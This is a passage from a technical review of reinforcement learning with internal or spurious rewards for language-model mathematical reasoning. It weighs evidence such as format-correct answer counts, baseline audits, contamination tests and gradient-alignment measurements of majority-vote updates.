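He and colleagues report these scores for the 30 questions of AIME 2024, but they are probably for AMC. Zuo and colleagues reported exactly 68.1% for the 7B model on AMC and 40.2% on AIME. *Dual Consensus* (2026) also ran TTRL on the 1.5B model and got 45.3% on AMC and 17.0% on AIME. Even if the benchmark's name is wrong, the comparison with voting still holds as long as both columns come from the same questions.

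### One prompt and ten updates

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported the most extreme result of this kind, after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one prompt for ten steps with a batch size of 64. Accuracy rose from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH500 and from 44.1% to 70.3% on AMC 2023. Training on one problem with gold rewards for 1,000 steps had given 78.6% on MATH500 and 61.9% on AMC 2023. Like EM-FT, the method lowers entropy directly, so it is not strictly reinforcement learning.

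Gao and colleagues trained without an answer, but they needed an answer key to choose the prompt, because they looked for a problem that the model got right about half the time. Their example asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The recorded answer is 12.8, but the correct value is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. Even if the selection counted 12.8 as correct, the error could not affect the entropy loss, which does not use the answer.

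The gains depended heavily on the starting model. The table gives average scores over four mathematics benchmarks, one logic puzzle benchmark and one programming benchmark.

| Starting model | Before | Trained on one problem | Trained on more problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 51.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 | 47.2 |
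| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained with gold rewards | 49.3 | 44.5 | 48.2 |

Only the two Qwen base models gained much, and the reported scores are peak values from an unstable method. Across 16 runs that differed only in random seed, average mathematics scores varied by as much as a factor of two. Gao and colleagues chose a sampling temperature of 0.5 for their final results partly because scores varied more at that setting, which made higher peaks possible. Someone who trained a model once could therefore get a much smaller gain. Accuracy peaked at around step 10 and then declined while the entropy loss continued to fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method reshapes the model's output distribution rather than teaching it anything.

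There seems to be no published replication of the full result. Gao and colleagues credit the first observation that an entropy loss alone could improve reasoning to Yiping Wang and colleagues, who had trained models on one example with gold rewards. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained Qwen3 models for ten steps on a single unanswerable question, using self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The training sharply reduced entropy, roughly halved the length of reasoning on unanswerable questions, and changed when the models declined to answer. This confirms that training on one unlabeled prompt can change a model's general behavior, but not that it improves mathematics.

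Gold rewards also work with very few problems. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight. By the time the reward leveled off, MATH500 accuracy had risen by 29.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 32.1 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and training on 2,048 problems had done no better by the same step. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 10.8 points. Eight answers cannot teach a model much mathematics, so the Qwen gains must come largely from better use of what the models had already learned.

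### Using small sets in practice

The most reasonable use of these methods is a short adaptation to a fixed set of perhaps a few dozen questions. The threshold, somewhere between 128 and 512 problems, comes from one model and one dataset, so it is not a general safety limit. Rahman and colleagues trained several models on 1,024 problems with majority voting, and only the math-specialized ones improved.

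Avoiding collapse also doesn't guarantee better answers to the training problems. In the wrong-majority run, benchmark scores rose while the model settled on wrong answers to the 32 training problems and stopped producing the right answers that had sometimes appeared among its samples. Monitoring the majority-vote reward would not have revealed this, because the reward rises whether the model settles on right or wrong answers.

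A user could keep the original model, take a majority vote over its samples, and compare both models on a few similar questions with known answers. Labeled examples can also help with training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) first trains on one labeled question to teach the model the task format. It then uses majority voting on the unlabeled test set, because training on the labeled question alone often overfits.

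## Tests of whether the gains reflect better reasoning

A trained model can score higher without reasoning better. It may have learned to put its answer where the grading program reads it, the test may have underrated the untrained model, or the benchmark's questions may have been in the pretraining data. Researchers have tested these explanations mostly on Qwen models. Some of the most useful tests don't involve internal rewards. If training on a reward unrelated to the right answers produces a similar gain, a gain of that size can't show that an internal reward taught the model anything.

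### Right answers in the wrong format

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues counted a MATH500 response as correct only if its answer was right and in the expected format, a LaTeX box. They checked the two requirements separately for Qwen2.5-3B, whose score under self-certainty rewards peaked at update 20 and then fell.

| Update | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format | All right answers |
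|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

The benchmark score depends on the first column, which rose by 28 in the first 20 updates, while the number of correct answers in any format fell by two. Training therefore raised the score by fixing the format of answers that were already correct. By update 40, almost every response had the right format, but the model gave 30 fewer correct answers than before training.

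Zhang and colleagues report 235 right answers at update 40 and conclude that reasoning had become much worse. They seem to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers, since 261 responses had a right answer in the right format. The real decline is about half what they describe.

These are net totals, so the model may have solved some new problems while failing others it had solved before, and noise could hide a real gain of a point or two. Even so, the count suggests that reasoning improved little, if at all, in this run. The same is probably true of Intuitor, which used the same base model, training problems and KL penalty, and made its whole MATH500 gain in the first ten updates.

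Fixing the format could add at most 31 correct answers here, or about six points. Better formatting alone could explain TTRL's 36.7-point gain on MATH500 only if the model there had started with much worse formatting.

### Starting scores that are too low

The chat-style prompt that left Qwen2.5-1.5B with 0.2% on GSM8K in Zhao and colleagues' Intuitor experiments also held back much larger models. Before Intuitor training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.3%, well below the 3B model's 67.3%, and Qwen3-14B scored only 48.0%, although it solved 79.4% of the much harder problems in MATH500. Training raised Qwen3-14B's GSM8K score by 38.4 points and its MATH500 score by 4.0, but didn't change its LiveCodeBench score. Qwen3-14B could already do competition mathematics and didn't need to learn grade-school arithmetic, so most of its GSM8K gain must come from handling the prompt or the answer format better.

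Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) looked for this problem in seven widely read papers, three of them about confidence rewards. Their audit, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compares each paper's score for the untrained model with the scores in Qwen's own releases or in a standardized evaluation called Sober Reasoning. Most of the papers gave the untrained model a much lower score. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a proper test. The papers' low scores for untrained models were probably caused by ordinary settings, such as the sampling temperature, the length limit and the way a program extracts answers from responses.

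The audit compares Intuitor's score with the untrained Qwen model's few-shot score, obtained by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The trained model did not surpass it. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't entirely fair to a model tested without examples, but they argue that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat a few examples, which require no training. EMPO had failed a similar test on Qwen2.5-3B, where five examples raised the MMLU-Pro score slightly more than training did.

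The disagreement over Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows that a model's starting score can be hard to establish. One audited paper reported a starting score of about 49% on MATH500, while the audit used 64.3%. In a LessWrong discussion of the audit, a reader found 49% believable because Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% with four worked examples. The auditors replied that the developers' figure was for the full MATH test set, and that two other research groups had measured about 64% on MATH500.

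The reader also pointed out that a better test might add 15 points to the trained models' scores too, which would leave the gains unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should test both versions of each model in the same way, but they knew of no released weights that would allow it. The audit therefore shows that many reported gains are unreliable, but not how large the real gains are.

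A low starting score can't explain every gain. The EMPO paper reports that the same untrained model scored 64.8% on MATH problems, in line with the audit, and that training added 13.2 points.

### Rewards unrelated to correctness

The paper with the 49% starting score is also the source of the most surprising result in this debate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with GRPO and changed only the reward. Besides gold rewards, they used four others:

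- The majority-vote reward used labels from 64 samples per problem, which they drew before training and never updated.
- The format reward paid any response with a nonempty answer box.
- The random reward paid each response with a probability of one half.
- The incorrect reward used only problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, and paid responses that gave that wrong answer.

The table shows the results on MATH500. The last column measures each gain from the audit's starting score instead.

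| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Incorrect | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Random rewards produced a gain 79% as large as the gain from majority voting. A 20-point improvement from a new internal reward, tested on this model alone, would therefore be no evidence that the reward itself had helped. Measured from the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards was about half the gain from majority voting. The vote therefore seems to contribute something, although the last column understates the gains if better testing would also raise the trained models' scores.

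Results for other models were very different. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with gold rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with rewards that carried some information about correctness. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models, and it consistently helped the Qwen models but often did nothing for the others. In the original TTRL paper, models outside the Qwen family also improved, though usually by less.

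Zhao and colleagues used a random reward as a control for Intuitor. Training on it severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, so Intuitor's gain on that model depended on its self-certainty reward. Given the format count, that reward may have helped mainly by favoring complete, properly formatted responses rather than better mathematics.

### Switching between familiar methods

Shao and colleagues compared responses before and after training to find out what had improved. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing Python code and then predicting the output, since it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this in 65.0% of its MATH500 responses. It was right in 60.9% of responses with code and 28.0% of those without. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with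 code to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

Qwen2.5-7B changed in the opposite direction. It used code in 92.2% of its responses at first, although it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Rewards that made it use less code raised its accuracy by an average of 30.6 points, and 93.9% of that gain came from problems on which it stopped using code. Both models improved by relying more on the method that already worked better for them.

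In a further test, Shao and colleagues changed only the start of the response, making each model begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Scores rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 36.2% to 60.4% for the 1.5B version. They fell from 41.6% to 22.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These results fit the idea that code helps only models that already use it well.

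Code can't be the whole explanation, however. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to responses containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH500. They suggest that training may also have reduced repetition.

### How random rewards can raise a score

Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a response is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, whether or not its answer is right. Even if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalized ones are too, so the updates don't favor correct answers on average.

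Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits the relative change in a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96 in one update, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This leaves more room to strengthen the model's existing habits. When they removed clipping in three ways, the main runs no longer improved within 650 steps, but runs with other random seeds improved or worsened by chance.

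Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting. When they gave a policy two equally good options, GRPO drifted toward the one that was more likely at the start, while a standard policy-gradient method did not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They derive a bound on the clipping bias and conclude that the bias is too small to be a useful learning signal. Clipping does lower the policy's entropy, but they find that lower entropy alone doesn't improve accuracy. This matters for RLIF because token-entropy rewards are designed to lower entropy.

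They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers. They argue that random rewards harm an accurate model less because it produces few wrong answers to reinforce. That explains why random rewards might do little harm to a strong model, but it does less to explain why they would improve it.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by separating the responses from the model that learns from them. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully selected data. They trained both versions on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, so both were rewarded for the same wrong answers. The test used synthetic arithmetic problems, with 16 runs for each combination.

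| Source of the responses | Mean gain, earlier version | Mean gain, later version | Best final score, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | +2.9 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from either set of responses, so its advantage must come from something in the model and not only from the accuracy of the responses.

The averages depend heavily on luck. The later version started at 13.5%, so the run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points. That run accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average, and the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. A paper that reported only one successful run could make random rewards look far more effective than they usually are.

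### Contamination and new problems

Qwen models may respond unusually to weak rewards because they have already seen the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of each benchmark problem and asked them to complete the text. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60% of the text, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. Wu and colleagues point out that most of the surprising gains from weak rewards come from Qwen2.5 models on older benchmarks such as MATH500, AMC and AIME.

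A high score is harder to interpret when a model remembers the questions, even though it may not remember the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 rely less on general reasoning and more on retrieving stored answers. If so, the gains should disappear on problems written after the model was trained.

To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. Only accurate rewards, not random or incorrect ones, produced steady gains on these problems beyond what the base model could do. An internal reward such as a majority vote falls between accurate and incorrect rewards, because the vote is right on some problems and wrong on others.

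The AIME results are similar. On the 2024 questions, random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for gold rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested the model on AIME 2025, which is more recent than its training data. Gold rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards, including majority voting, changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. With 30 questions, 4.5 points is little more than one extra right answer. Contamination could explain the contrast, but so could a difference in difficulty between the two years.

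Shao and colleagues, however, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling stored answers. But when they retold a problem as a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorized types of problems and ways of solving them, rather than individual answers.

Mao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that contamination isn't always necessary, because they generated their test problems themselves. In another experiment, they used random rewards and replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a certain format. The best of 32 runs still raised OLMo-2's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in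 every run.

This training contained no mathematics to learn, so the model must already have had the ability. Part of the improvement may be better formatting, because the instruction specifies an answer format. A low starting score was a poor guide to what a model could do. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints both scored 3.5% before training, but with gold rewards one reached at most 8.5% and the other 55%.

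Contamination may explain much of Qwen2.5's gains on MATH500, but these results show that uninformative rewards can also bring out skills on problems the model has never seen. Under either explanation, a large gain from RLIF can come from abilities the model already had.

### Coverage at large k

Pass@k tests more directly whether training adds new solutions. A model that has learned to solve problems it could not solve before should outperform the original even when both get many attempts. Sharpening tends to raise pass@1 but lower pass@k at large $k$, as in the ten-problem example, because rare correct answers become rarer.

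Yue and colleagues found this pattern even with gold rewards. In the EMPO experiments, the base model caught up with the trained one as $k$ grew and sometimes overtook it.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper objected that a model with a broad enough distribution can eventually produce any text, so one success in many attempts may be weak evidence of what the model can do. This objection is stronger for benchmarks whose answers can be guessed. On AIME, random guessing would have a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1024 of 64%, so it mattered that Yue and colleagues had also read some of the solutions.

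In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test, training with gold rewards took the model beyond the base model's limits on problems it could not have memorized. Reinforcement learning may therefore be able to extend a model's abilities when the rewards are accurate and the task is suitable, but the test doesn't show that internal rewards can do the same.

He and colleagues examine in an appendix whether internal rewards truly improve capabilities. Their evidence is that single responses after TTRL beat the untrained models' majority votes. More votes would not have closed the gap, since the 1.5B model's majority-vote score peaked at 38.4% with 32 responses and slipped to 37.3% with 1,024.

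The comparison of majority votes doesn't support He et al.'s conclusion that TTRL lets a model solve a broader range of problems. A majority vote fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one, even if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time. Beating the base model's vote shows that the most frequent answer changed from wrong to right on some problems, but the base model may already have been able to solve those problems. Showing a broader range would require comparing pass@k before and after training.

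Even a change in the most frequent answer may not come from better reasoning. If correct solutions are long and often get cut off at the length limit, a wrong answer with shorter solutions can be the most frequent. Training that shortens the responses would let the correct solutions finish, which might make the correct answer the most frequent instead. This could easily have happened with TTRL, which made the 1.5B model's responses much shorter.

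### Matching the gains without training

If the untrained model can get the same score with a different prompt or a different way of choosing answers, the ability did not require training. Majority voting is the simplest example, and figures from He and colleagues show how much of TTRL's gain it reproduces. A vote between two responses, with ties broken at random, is right exactly as often as a single response, so their two-response score can serve as the baseline.

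| Model | Two responses | 1,024 responses | One response after TTRL | Share of the gain from voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.1 | 37.3 | 48.9 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.2 | 50.8 | 68.1 | 50% |

Voting alone thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest must come from something else, such as the model becoming generally better at finishing and presenting its answers.

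Changing the prompt can produce much of the score gain from training on these rewards. The blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that putting meaningless LaTeX placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points without any training. That is 72% of the gain *Spurious Rewards* reported from majority-vote rewards and 91% of the gain from random ones. Starting the response with a sentence about Python raised the score by 15.0 points, or 55% of the majority-vote gain.

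Placeholder text can't plausibly improve a model's reasoning, so its effect shows that the default prompt made this model look much weaker than it was. After training with majority-vote rewards, the model still scored about eight points higher than the untrained model did with the placeholder prompt, so prompting doesn't explain the whole gain.

EM-INF also improved results without training, but Agarwal and colleagues' result comes from a larger model doing scientific programming, so we can't use it to estimate what share of a mathematics gain comes from sharpening.

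### Which explanations remain

The tests cover different models, and a result for one model often doesn't hold for another. The table lists the conclusions that the evidence supports most directly.

| Test | What it rules out | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Counting right answers in any format | A large early gain in reasoning on MATH500 under self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Training from a properly measured starting score | A weak baseline as the whole explanation for EMPO's gain | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
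| Random rewards on MATH500 | Treating a large gain as proof that the reward is informative | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Random rewards as a control for Intuitor | The idea that any reward would have worked | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Random rewards on synthetic problems | Contamination as a necessary condition for such gains | OLMo-2-7B |
| Comparison with the base model's majority vote | Sharpening of each problem separately as the whole explanation for TTRL's gain | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B |

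The case for better reasoning is weakest for Qwen2.5-3B, where counting right answers in the wrong format tests it most directly. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompts and random rewards reproduce much of the gain on MATH500, but part of it remains unexplained. There is the least evidence for the Llama and OLMo-2 models that improved under Intuitor. Their gains of four to seven points on MATH are more interesting because random rewards usually fail to help these families. Determining whether their reasoning improved would require a similar count of right answers in the wrong format.

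## Gradient measurements: why wrong majority labels can still help

Majority-vote training with TTRL made single responses more accurate than the starting model's majority vote, which would have been the limit if training only moved the model toward its initial most frequent answer on each problem. On MATH500, the majority vote over 64 responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of problems. After training, single responses were right about 83% of the time, and the majority vote reached 85.2%. With the 1.5B model on AMC, single-response accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of the initial majority vote over 16 responses. Many majority answers must have changed from wrong to right, although the rewards always favored the current majority.

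Zuo and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the model votes again at every step, so better answers produce better labels. This could sustain an improvement, but it doesn't explain what first corrects a wrong majority. The second, which they call "Lucky Hit", is that a wrong label still gives the correct reward of 0 to every wrong answer that doesn't match it. On AIME 2024, the initial majority answer was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those from an answer key. The model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of responses.

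The 92% figure overstates the quality of the rewards. Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with one sixth of the rollouts. GRPO gives each of these an advantage of +2.24 and every other rollout −0.45, so half of the update's total weight reinforces a wrong answer. Any correct rollouts are among those that get −0.45. Lucky hits can make stray answers and unfinished responses rarer, but they can't help the right answer overtake the wrong label on that problem, so the correction has to come from updates on other problems.

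### How much of an update comes from one prompt

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the puzzle by looking at whole batches. The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that response more likely. GRPO multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage and adds up the results, first for each prompt and then over the $B$ prompts in the batch:

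$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{ij}\mid q_i)$$

The model then takes one step based on the total $G$, so its answers to each problem change mostly because of the other problems in the batch.

To measure this effect, Wilson and colleagues compared a small step along a prompt's own gradient with a step along another prompt's gradient. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the step along the prompt's own gradient changed the model's output on that prompt only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as the other step did. Across three models, in batches of 64 or 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient produced between 0.09% and 0.83% of the change that the whole batch produced.

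This is the basis for the paper's claim that a prompt's own label causes less than 1% of the change in its output. The percentage depends on the measure of change, which grows with the square of the step size. A step ten times as long made it about 100 times as large. If we take square roots, a prompt's own gradient accounts for about 3% to 9% of the movement, which is still a small share.

One update on a wrong label can therefore do little harm to the model's accuracy on that problem. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the majority-vote update would still have raised the probability of a correct response on 82% of them.

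### Why unrelated errors cancel

Where the majority answer is right, majority-vote and gold rewards are identical. The two updates differ only because of prompts with a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-b)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $b$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that is missing. The length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{gold}}$ is the misdirection, $R$. Shrinkage alone is similar to a lower learning rate, while misdirection turns the update away from gold. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

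$$\cos(G_{\text{mv}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-b}{\sqrt{(1-b)^2+R^2}}$$

After 20 training steps, for example, $b$ was 0.02 and $R$ was 0.24. The majority-vote update therefore went 98% as far in the gold update's direction as the gold update itself, but pointed 14 degrees away from it.

Misdirection can stay small even with many wrong labels because errors in unrelated directions partly cancel when they are added. Suppose each prompt contributes one unit in a useful direction that all prompts share, and an error of six units in a direction of its own. The useful parts of $B$ prompts add up to $B$ units. The squared length of the summed errors consists of $B$ terms of $6^2$, plus cross terms between different prompts, which average zero when the directions are unrelated. The squared length is therefore about $36B$, and the length is about $6\sqrt{B}$.

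| Prompts in the batch | Shared signal | Unrelated errors | Angle from the useful direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 81° |
| 36 | 36 | 36 | 45° |
| 256 | 256 | 96 | 21° |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 192 | 11° |

Now suppose that every error also includes half a unit in the same wrong direction. These parts add up to $0.5B$, which is half the signal at any batch size, so the update stays at least 27 degrees off.

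The general formula for vectors $v_i$ with a root-mean-square length $s$ and an average pairwise alignment $\rho$ is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big[1+(B-1)\rho\big]$$

The length grows as $\sqrt{B}$ when $\rho=0$, but when $\rho$ is above zero it eventually grows in proportion to $B$, with the change at around $1/\rho$ prompts. For gold gradients in the three models Wilson and colleagues checked, the change occurred at 37 to 66 prompts.

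They conclude that how closely the errors align matters more than how many there are. This is strictly true only for very large batches. At any fixed batch size, halving the number of unrelated errors still reduces the length of their sum by about 30%.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* seems to reach a less hopeful conclusion. Its upper bound on the trained model's error adds in full the share of prompts with a wrong majority answer, and training on more prompts doesn't reduce that share. But an upper bound has to cover the worst case, in which the wrong labels all push the model in the same direction. We need measurements to know whether real errors do this.

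### Comparing rewards on the same responses

Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of several hundred mathematics problems and stored each response's gradient, compressed to 65,536 numbers. The gradients don't depend on the reward, so the researchers could calculate the update for any reward by reweighting the same stored gradients. This removes the differences in sampling that complicate comparisons between training runs.

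Even two gold updates from different prompts point in noticeably different directions, because much of each gradient is specific to its prompt. The researchers therefore split the prompts into halves and compared a majority-vote update on one half with a gold update on the other. As a benchmark, they compared two gold updates in the same way. They also corrected for sampling noise, using

$$c = \frac{\cos(\text{majority},\text{gold})}{\sqrt{\cos(\text{gold},\text{gold})\,\cos(\text{majority},\text{majority})}}$$

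where each cosine compares the two halves. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is $0.834/\sqrt{0.842\times0.831}\approx 1.00$. The result estimates the cosine between the two updates in an unlimited batch, although sampling error can push it slightly above 1.

| Model | Prompts | Gold and gold | Majority vote and gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
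| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

Majority-vote updates align with gold updates almost as closely as gold updates align with each other. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For the Llama models, the intervals are wide enough that the true angle between majority-vote and gold updates could be 20 degrees or more.

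Gold gradients align across prompts more than the errors do, which explains this agreement. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the gold gradients of two prompts was 0.022 where the majority label was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. For the errors, the average cosines in the same two cases were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward. The length of the summed errors grew as the square root of the batch size, as the theory predicts for unrelated directions.

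These comparisons leave out prompts on which all 16 responses earned the same gold reward, because such prompts contribute nothing to the gold update. On some of them every response is wrong, so a majority vote can only reinforce a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256 prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. By their figures, the update for that batch pointed about 28 degrees away from the gold update. The extra errors cancel on average, but a batch of 256 prompts is too small for them to cancel fully.

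### Random errors and errors with a common rule

Wilson and colleagues used the same stored gradients to test the role of alignment directly. They flipped some of the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. In one version, they chose the responses at random. In another, they flipped the same number by a fixed rule, taking the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. They also tested votes and certainty rewards.

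| Reward | Responses scored differently from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold, 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold, 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.96 |
| Trained reward model | — | 0.98 |
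| Intuitor | — | 0.90 |
| Intuitor, length controlled | — | 0.97 |
| Response length alone | — | −0.42 |

Random flips shrink the expected update but preserve its direction. After 20% of rewards are flipped, a correct response earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so the expected update is 60% as long. Since this result follows from algebra, the experiment mainly confirms that the measurements are accurate. The length rule, a more informative test, flips the same share of rewards but makes every prompt's error favor the same kind of response, and the cosine falls to 0.29.

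*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes noisy rewards with a related quantity,

$$J = 1 - \text{false negative rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

Learning goes in the right direction when $J$ is positive and reverses when it is negative. For a majority vote, $J$ is 1 on a prompt with a right label. When the label is wrong, every correct response is a false negative, so $J$ is minus the share of incorrect responses that match the label. If labels are right on 37% of prompts, as on AIME 2024, and each wrong label matches a sixth of the incorrect responses, the average $J$ is $0.37 - 0.63/6 \approx 0.27$. This is a better argument for lucky hits than reward accuracy is, because it shows that wrong labels do less harm to the batch when wrong answers are scattered. The argument still depends on right labels helping the model with other problems.

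Shrinkage can also limit accuracy however long training lasts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO with randomly flipped rewards still improves on the reference policy but settles at a lower accuracy than with clean rewards. One likely reason is that noise weakens the reward while leaving any KL penalty at full strength. Wilson and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so their runs don't test this.

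Intuitor's cosine of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, which a larger batch would not remove. Much of this angle comes from response length, since controlling for length raises the cosine to 0.97. Length had a far larger effect in Qwen2.5-7B, where controlling for it raised the cosine from 0.54 to 0.96. Under Intuitor's original settings, this model collapsed almost immediately and kept adding unrelated problems to its responses. The two Llama models, which can already follow instructions, had cosines of only 0.76 to 0.79 after controlling for length. Intuitor's reward therefore departs from gold most clearly in models that already follow instructions, though these were also the only models from another family.

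### What the shared direction might be

The measurements also limit what the useful shared direction can contain. On a prompt with a wrong majority answer, the majority-vote reward minus the gold reward is +1 for responses with the popular wrong answer, −1 for correct responses and 0 for all others. The error on that prompt is therefore the direction that favors the popular wrong answer over the right one. Wilson and colleagues found that these errors have almost nothing in common across prompts.

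On these prompts, the shared part of the gold update must therefore come from something that right and popular wrong responses have in common and the remaining responses lack, rather than from preferring right answers to popular wrong ones. Both kinds of response might contain sounder reasoning, but they might also simply reach an answer within the length limit and put it in the expected format.

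In the gold run, the share of responses with no extractable answer fell from 33% at the first step to 16% by step 8. The gold and majority-vote rewards both give such responses 0, so both train the model to finish. A reward for giving any boxed answer would have tested this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include one. The average update from a random reward stayed near zero. Majority voting therefore provides a real signal, although part of it may concern presentation.

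The single-problem experiments of He and colleagues also suggest that the useful part is very general. Training on one problem whose highest-reward responses were mostly wrong corrected the answers to two others. This could come from a habit common to most problems, but not from cancellation between prompts, since each run had only one prompt.

### Wrong majorities on held-out problems

To see whether these updates correct wrong majorities in practice, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on problems from DeepScaleR, a set of about 29,000. They used gold rewards in one run and majority-vote rewards in the other, and gave both runs the same 256 prompts at each step. They then tested the models on MATH500, sampling 64 responses per problem.

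The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After 20 steps of training with majority-vote rewards, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 and had become wrong on three of the other 68. The model had not trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from training on other problems, which changed the shared parameters.

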